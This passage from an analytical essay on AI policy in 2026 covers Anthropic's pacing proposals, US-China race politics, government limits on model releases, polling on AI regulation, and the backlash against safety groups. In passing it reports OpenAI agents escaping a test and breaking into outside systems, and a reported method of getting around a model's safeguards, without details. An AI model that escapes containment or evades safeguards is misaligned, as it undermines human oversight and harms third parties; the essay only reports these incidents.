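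Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it designs its proposals to slow the largest companies and help their challengers. In his exchange with Baker, he rejected what he called a "false choice" between giving power to a chosen few through regulation and spreading it widely without regulation. He pointed to SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He exaggerates slightly when he says that SB 53 exempts everyone below its threshold, because a smaller company that trains a very large model still has some duties. An ordinary start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model has none. Amodei has also argued that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them are its customers. That gives Anthropic a good reason to protect companies that buy Claude, but not those that want to replace it.

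The power to block models is the hardest of Anthropic's requests to explain as regulatory capture. It would give officials, including ones hostile to the company, control over its most valuable product, and Anthropic had already lost nearly three weeks of sales to export controls that summer. Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, which adds to the risk. A rule could still favour Anthropic if the tests copied its methods, because it would pass easily while rivals had to rebuild theirs. Karpf suspects something like this of Amodei's plans generally. Whoever writes the tests could reduce the advantage by setting results that a model must achieve and letting each developer choose how to achieve them.

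The proposed wait would protect whichever developer was ahead when it became law if it applied to everyone. Suppose one developer finishes a frontier model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 March. If both must wait 75 days before using their models to improve the next ones, the leader starts on 17 March and the rival on 15 May, so the leader keeps its whole lead. If the rule applies only to a model better than any existing one, the rival can start on 1 March, 16 days before the leader. Amodei told Baker that he would prefer to limit the very best models and leave those catching up alone, which matches the second version.

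Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait costs the company much less than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect it to ruin the business. They may have liked the delay because it reduced the risk of an accident, or because they expected a law that would slow competitors too, but the rise in price alone is not enough to tell which.

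The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiver best, because the waiver would restrict none of the companies asking for it and could let them agree on how quickly to compete. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". He was attacking the whole essay, but the accusation is much stronger against the waiver than against a test that Anthropic might fail. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only talks about safety methods, required the companies to publish what they agreed, and let smaller developers take part.

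Yandle's question also applies to the other camp. Overriding state laws without a federal replacement would spare start-ups some paperwork, as the advocates of speed say, but it would also free Meta and OpenAI from rules written mainly for companies of their size. Chip sales to China raise the same issue. Anthropic wants to restrict them, which would hold back Chinese competitors, though Amodei notes that the company also refuses to sell its own services to companies under Chinese control. Nvidia would lose sales if Congress tightened the restrictions. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, so legislators have to judge the controls by their likely effects on China's progress and on the danger from AI.

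## What governments gain from faster AI development

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a government to impose the limit. If governments also gain from faster development, Amodei is asking one of its beneficiaries to slow it down. The American government matters most because most leading developers are American. It has strong reasons to want them to move fast, but in the summer of 2026 it held back new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

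### Investment, weapons, exports and donations

AI spending is now large enough to affect the whole economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, roughly 2.5 percent of America's annual output of around $30 trillion. The boost to American growth is smaller, because the companies build some data centres abroad and import many of their chips. But a president who slowed AI would risk losing investment before the next election.

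President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), attributes growth and investment to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion. Biden's AI order was still in force that year, so deregulation cannot have started the AI boom, though it may have helped it along.

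The military wants better AI too. The Pentagon more than doubled its annual AI budget request between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and buy the most advanced models from several suppliers. The memorandum also directs them to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or alter a system the military depends on.

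The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic helps explain why officials wanted those terms. Buying from several companies also makes one company's refusal matter less, because a replacement is already installed. Government policy has therefore made it more likely that a rival will supply whatever a cautious developer withholds in military work.

Washington also wants other countries to depend on American technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) announced a programme to sell allies complete packages of chips, models, security and applications. A country that runs its hospitals and schools on such a package would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese one, so selling early is an advantage. The National (2026) reports that the administration is also expanding Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply of chips, minerals and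 energy for AI.

Political donations benefit politicians rather than the country. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and $1 million from Altman personally. The six companies' donations were about 2.5 percent of the total, too little to explain a national policy. The much larger sums in the midterm campaigns went to both sides.

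Personal ties may matter more. Transformer points out that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and that Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon. But a president who already wanted faster AI development would naturally appoint people like them. Officials changing their position after a donation or a job offer would be stronger evidence of influence.

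A government also has a reason for caution that companies lack. The developers Gan describes consider only their own losses from a catastrophe, whereas a government is responsible for everyone in the country. But an official who takes credit for growth this year may have left office before anything goes wrong. A government may also fear a rival's victory more than an accident, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such enmity makes competitors less careful. The danger the US government will accept therefore depends partly on what it believes about China.

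### How the race with China became policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence companies noticed at once. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman warned US intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

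The story gained official backing in 2021, when a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the release of ChatGPT, some of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They made slowing China their main goal.

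Trump continued to treat AI development as a race but changed the strategy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said its quality showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, opens with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for faster data centre construction, more government purchases of AI, and less regulation, including by states.

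### One race with two finish lines

Both camps used the race to argue for what they wanted. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or face a stronger, AI-equipped alliance if they did not. Some of the people behind Biden's chip controls had similar concerns about AI. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded two think tanks that influenced the administration's thinking. (Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its own main funder, which makes its criticism of this network more credible.)

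The aggressive side used competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047 on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran television advertisements about the AI race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the planned AI Action Plan and used it to support every request, including faster data centre construction and weaker copyright limits on training data.

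People can use the same AI race to justify opposite policies because they disagree about what winning means. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, every advanced chip sold to China helps a rival get there. Krishnan calls the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks says America wins if the world runs on its technology. In their view, selling chips to China can be a success, because Chinese companies that use Nvidia's chips have less reason to develop their own.

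This helps explain why the administration warns about China but also lets Nvidia sell it powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the loosened export controls as a sign that the United States is not racing consistently. That is a fair conclusion about a race to AGI, but the sales fit a race for customers.

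Anthropic's comments on the Action Plan show how hard it is to separate the camps by their language. Abiri quotes the company's support for strengthening American "dominance" and its request to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment". Anthropic and Google both appealed to national security in their comments, but Anthropic asked the government to develop the ability to test any powerful model quickly, while Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

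### What China seems to want

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, raise growth and help with the country's demographic problems. The latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence" without committing to one. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in several funding rounds and a share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

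However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power they don't have. If they could buy more chips, their priorities might change.

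Most of this evidence consists of public statements, and Abiri cautions that Beijing's internal discussions are opaque. Rendall and colleagues therefore claim only that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, which is enough to challenge anyone who treats such a race as a known fact.

A company that wants to sell factory software may still build a model that is good at breaking into computers. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this, which is a security concern whether or not China's government wants superintelligence.

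The American account of an AI race could also cause one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, governments could race because each expects the other to, and a document announcing that one of them is racing makes that more likely.

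### Abiri's case against giving up regulation

Abiri focuses more on what people use the AI race to justify than on whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained in the race does more for national security than any safety rule could, so governments should win first and regulate later.

The belief that a country's survival depends on the AI race makes it easy to oppose a rule without examining it. A senator would normally ask what a testing law costs and which accidents it might prevent, but under this belief even a cheap and useful test looks unpatriotic. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said in 2025 that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". The same warning can be used against a safety test, a privacy law or a copyright claim, so it does little to help a legislator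 judge any of them.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first makes the country safer despite the dangers of rushing.

The best evidence against a lasting American lead is that Chinese models have been catching up. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Some of that narrowing may be misleading, because no model can get far ahead on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. But more recent evidence also suggests that leads are short. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came close to them within about eight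 months.

A lead of eight months could still be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work during such a period. Past gaps don't show how long a lead would last in those conditions. The argument also depends on the leader using its time for safety, which a government that opposes safety rules has made less likely.

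Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers. He compares AI regulation to environmental standards, which he says did not destroy the car industry and helped create Tesla and BYD. Clear rules can also reduce legal uncertainty. These are good arguments for published safety plans and efficient tests, but not for pacing, which is meant to slow developers down. Supporters of Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait have to argue that the added safety is worth the delay.

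Abiri fears that deregulated AI will help criminals attack computer systems and help small groups make biological weapons. But if American AI capabilities reach China within months, restricting only American models will not protect anyone for long, because a Chinese open-weight model may soon offer the same help. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Abiri, Narayanan and Kapoor all support, avoids this problem.

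### When Washington held models back

Trump abandoned an earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order on 21 May over fears that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients. The draft would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days early. The final version cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

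Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government can use that time to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

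Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed something very close to a licence. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed a small group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice quoted in Willison, 2026).

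The reason for the ban is disputed. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) cites reports that Amazon had shown officials a way around Mythos 5's safeguards and that the White House worried about China gaining access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic after their quarrel over military uses.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, even though the company had accepted a deal with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The request suggests that punishment was not the whole explanation, but the quarrel may have influenced how harshly officials acted, since Anthropic received an order that took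 effect immediately rather than a request.

OpenAI had expected to release GPT-5.6 in stages, but not for the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration lifted the limits within two weeks, after the Commerce Department's AI centre tested the model.

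These delays cost American companies sales while Chinese developers were catching up. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that the delays could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The administration therefore does not always choose speed. But fear of China also seems to have contributed to the ban on Anthropic's models, so a government can use the race with China to justify restrictions as well as deregulation.

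### Restraining the race or joining it

In June and July, the government limited who could use finished models but left Anthropic and OpenAI free to train new ones. Such limits can keep dangerous models out of use, and they also give the government power over developers without slowing development.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order increases the power of both the White House and the leading developers. The order does not define a "trusted partner" or limit how long such partners may have a model to themselves. Government agencies are to design the system with AI developers, and the order names no other group. A small company's larger competitors could therefore help decide who gets the best models first.

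The events of the summer support only part of this argument. Officials gained great power over releases, but Anthropic and OpenAI lost customers and complained, which suggests they did not see the arrangement as a favour. GPT-5.6 also reached the public within weeks. The companies could still benefit later if the arrangement keeps out newcomers.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. Any effective mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But this test is secret. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the wider framework in early August and did not publish it either. Published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials as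 well as companies. Without them, a developer cannot easily tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to less. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) stresses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that these promises are voluntary.

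They had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies then accepted:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

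A company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also hire their own auditors, so Karpf's question about who pays the people doing the checking applies here too. The audits could still uncover problems, and in Gan's model extra safety work reduces the danger, even though the Accord does not slow the race.

The Accord also gives the government a regular role in the companies' safety work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding commitments would make the audits harder to ignore, but they would slow the race only if the new rules also limited training or the use of AI to build better AI.

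So far the government has restrained releases and enlarged its own role, but it has let the companies set the pace of development. Its willingness to restrain the race would be tested if a dangerous American model were ready and China had one almost as good, because delaying the American model would then mean accepting the loss that Trump feared in May.

### China and the European Union

China has made a similar trade. Its 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering a service. The final version dropped the general licence and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept political content rules, security assessments and the registration of algorithms. Abiri sees this as a narrower form of the Regulation Sacrifice, because Beijing removed obstacles to development without giving up ideological control. The US government has also relaxed rules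 on developers while keeping power over the uses it fears.

The European Union shares the ambition but has adopted more rules. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness. Yet European law requires frontier developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models and to report serious incidents. Europe has fewer such developers than America, so strict rules are less of a burden on its own companies. But a region that has fallen behind may feel more pressure to hurry.

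International meetings have also shifted their focus towards growth. The 2023 summit in Britain concentrated on safety, though Abiri notes that its declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a G20 meeting in North Carolina that September, opens with productivity and competitiveness.

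This shift is weaker evidence of a general incentive than it looks. MeriTalk points out that the New Delhi wording matches the Trump administration's positions, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. Some governments may have signed because they wanted faster growth, and others to keep good relations with Washington. China's decision to drop its general licence in 2023 is better evidence, since Beijing was not trying to please the United States.

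## How the two-camp framing affects the public and lawmakers

Politicians decide how far to restrain AI partly based on what they think voters want. Pollsters often measure voters' views by making people choose between two policies, and the results can depend heavily on which two they offer.

### One ban, two results

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and takes part in the debate over regulating it, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of such choices. The table shows six results from the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

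| Options offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards, or a ban | 47% | 38% |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards, or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% |

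The second row shows that most Americans would prefer something other than a ban on making AI more powerful, although the first row alone suggests that most want one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Those choices are consistent for a person who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell by 19 points once the alternative included safeguards.

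A two-option question is fair when there are only two options. If Congress could pass only a ban or nothing, 63 to 17 would be the right figure. Local ballots can also limit voters to two options. In November 2026, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). If the institute's poll is any guide, some of those voters would have accepted a data centre with safeguards, but they could not express that on a yes-or-no ballot.

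The institute recruited from online panels that people choose to join, so its respondents may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct. This matters less for the 19-point shift, because similar people answered both questions. The wording is a bigger problem. The "ban" would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe. The "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which is more extreme than the position of someone like Sacks, who wants AI companies to pay for harm their products cause. The data-centre safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was about AI safety.

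### Voters who want safety and the lead

Americans also care about staying ahead of China, though how strongly they seem to care depends on who describes the survey results. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10, and RAND concluded that the public saw AI as a competition America must win. The two results are closer than they sound, since 77 percent of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important, but thinking it "somewhat important" is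 a weak basis for giving up safety rules.

Many voters want both AI rules and a lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research found majorities for each, and that most voters chose stricter rules when asked to accept a possible loss of the lead. The results of a Politico poll that September were less clear. In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The polls used different samples in different months, but Change Research also asked about rules while Politico asked about slowing down, and some people may want rules without a slowdown.

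In an October poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The two-camp picture fits the public poorly, because few people who are optimistic about AI want less regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 83 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. Most of the other optimists said the government had done about the right amount, leaving only about 4 percent of optimists who said it had done too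 much. The percentages for optimists are imprecise because only 7 percent of the 1,330 respondents, or roughly 90 people, expected a very positive impact.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared safety and innovation more carefully in an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. They used a conjoint experiment, which measures what people value by having them choose between whole packages. Each person saw pairs of imaginary policies that aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. For example, one pair might include a national, government-run policy for safety and an international, company-run policy for innovation.

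A single choice like this doesn't show which feature mattered. But the other features roughly balance out across thousands of varied pairs, so the researchers could compare how often people chose policies aimed at safety and policies aimed at innovation. People chose the safety policies about 56 percent of the time and the innovation policies about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and more modest in India. China was the only country where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

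The experiment also sets up a dichotomy, because no policy in it could aim at both safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg partly make up for this by having people rate each policy separately on a seven-point scale. Policies with the less popular features still scored above the midpoint on average. Most people preferred safety, but they did not reject a policy simply because it promoted innovation.

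People may not see two goals as competing until someone tells them so. In a 2018 experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans first read that the US and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a message urging heavy investment to stay ahead, and others read one of two warnings that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. All of them were asked whether the US should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China on safety. The correlation between the answers was -0.05, so people who favored more investment were about as likely as others to favor cooperation.

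Only one message, a warning that quoted Elon Musk, changed opinions much. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent, and its readers were more likely to treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. The other warning, which quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had little effect. The result is therefore fragile, and it is about weapons rather than company policy. But it suggests that a message can lead people to see an either-or choice where they had not seen one.

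### Camps in the news

Most people learn about AI policy from others who have already divided it into two camps. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three main debates, one of which was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. On moral questions, the professionals tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both. Voters in the polls seem to mix them more readily.

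Anthis and colleagues also suggest that careful messages lose their qualifications as they spread. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate the industry strictly, but an investor may hear only the first part. That fits Altman's remark about Yudkowsky's part in the founding of OpenAI. However, the researchers stress that they did not measure the effects of such messages.

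American news outlets with different political leanings emphasize different AI dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to find and classify the dangers described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between 2022 and 2024. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about economic, social and environmental harm. Both sides reported dangers, so a conservative reader was not simply getting the aggressive camp's view.

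Two labels can also hide disagreements about goals. Gage points out that one tracker of campaign spending sorts AI-focused political funds into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The pro-safety group includes both the network that Anthropic supports, which wants to prevent catastrophes, and funds backed by tech workers, unions and Democratic donors, which mainly want to reduce the industry's political power. A candidate backed by one cannot count on support from the other. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) includes a third story, from scholars who stress surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias, and argues that the stories people tell about AI's risks limit what governments consider doing.

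No published experiment seems to have tested the two-camp framing itself. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest one, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictional politician, or read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

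The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had started with the opposite view, which brought opinions closer together. They did not make people more active. Readers of the optimistic statement became 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and readers of the balanced one 3.5 points less willing, while the pessimistic statement had no clear effect. About two months later, the statements had no detectable effect on what policies people wanted.

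Each person read only one statement, which concerned jobs and the economy, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they see two camps disagree about how fast to develop AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same facts about a proposed law on safety testing, and also telling half of them that the cautious camp supports it and the aggressive camp opposes it. They could then compare how many people in each group supported the law, and how many other policies people in each group could think of.

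Other experiments support the narrower point that one-sided messages affect views on regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about harm to jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public more than warnings about extinction. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the results. Their finding doesn't mean that talk of extinction makes people overlook present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested that idea, and their results did not support it.

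### What a debate about pace leaves out

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) recounts that two days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in his announcement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, later that day.

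A kill switch doesn't settle how fast companies should develop AI, because a company could keep a reliable one and still train its next model as quickly as it liked. The idea is popular, at least in the abstract. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but respondents were not told how it would work or what it would cost.

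The incident also raises questions that nobody can answer by choosing a faster or slower pace:

- **Liability.** Who should pay Hugging Face for its losses, and does OpenAI owe more if it ignored a known weakness in its tests?
- **Enforcement of existing rules.** Did the break-in violate computer crime laws, and whom can prosecutors charge if no person ordered it?
- **Competition law.** If customers lose trust in one developer, can they move to another, or have a few companies bought up the alternatives?

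In the autumn of 2026, people debating pacing treated competition law mainly as an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Sacks and other opponents of new rules brought up liability as a substitute for testing before release, which associated it with one side of the debate. A legislator who proposes stronger liability may therefore look like an opponent of testing, although Amodei supports both. None of the poll options in the AI Policy Institute's report offered voters liability or competition law.

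California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue AI developers over serious harm, but Andreessen Horowitz's campaign turned the debate into one about the race with China. The bill's successor, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure and leaves out that power to sue. This history doesn't prove that the China argument caused the change, because SB 1047 also faced many other objections and a milder bill was always more likely to pass.

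Officials can still act without joining that argument. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general modelled the lawsuit on New Mexico's case against Meta, and they did not need a new AI law or an opinion about how quickly OpenAI should train its next model.

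The language of speed can also hide agreement. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. An opponent can attack the slowdown without discussing the tests. Trump rejected a slowdown that month, but later the same month he signed an accord under which six companies promised audits. The accord was voluntary, so he and Van Hollen were still far apart, but they were closer on checking models than a debate about speed would suggest.

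### The campaign against AI safety groups

The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon on 8 September 2026 drew more than 170 million views on X. Within days, critics were calling people who shared his fears effective altruists, after a movement that tries to work out by reason and evidence how to do the most good. Many of its followers work on AI safety. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes such attacks as a way for Trump and other opponents of regulation to discredit wider public worries before they lead to laws.

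*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the campaign. Johnston, a critic of the AI industry, used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted those from several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and some attacked METR, the evaluator Anthropic favours. All nine lines of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on pacing.

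Johnston traces much of this activity to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three political groups opposed to AI regulation, including Leading the Future. But some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so the analysis can't show how large a part those accounts played in the whole conversation. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because people who read the same viral post will often respond in the same week. Messages between the groups, or payments to the people posting, would be much stronger evidence.

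The other side makes the same accusation. Wang argues in the *Stanford Review* that effective altruists coordinated the calls for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the AI employees' petition in July. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, a conference talk and a political donation, and links Encode to it through its funders. The petition had more than a thousand signatures and was published a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, so preparation probably began before the disclosure. Wang is therefore right that the petition was organised, but that doesn't show that the signatories were insincere or wrong about the danger. The incident that made the petition urgent was also OpenAI's own accident.

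Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. American companies may not give to federal candidates directly, so these rankings count donations from their employees and political committees. The donations are a good reason to read both bills closely, but they don't help anyone decide whether a kill switch would work. A reader who learns only about the donations can assign the bills to a camp without knowing what they would do.

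The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) goes further, comparing safety evaluators to the people who moderated social media. It says that supposedly neutral experts are again using friends in government and industry to make themselves overseers of a technology. The concern about evaluators' independence is reasonable, and Karpf raises a similar one. But the paper also criticizes METR's chief executive for having supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR can judge how well a model hacks.

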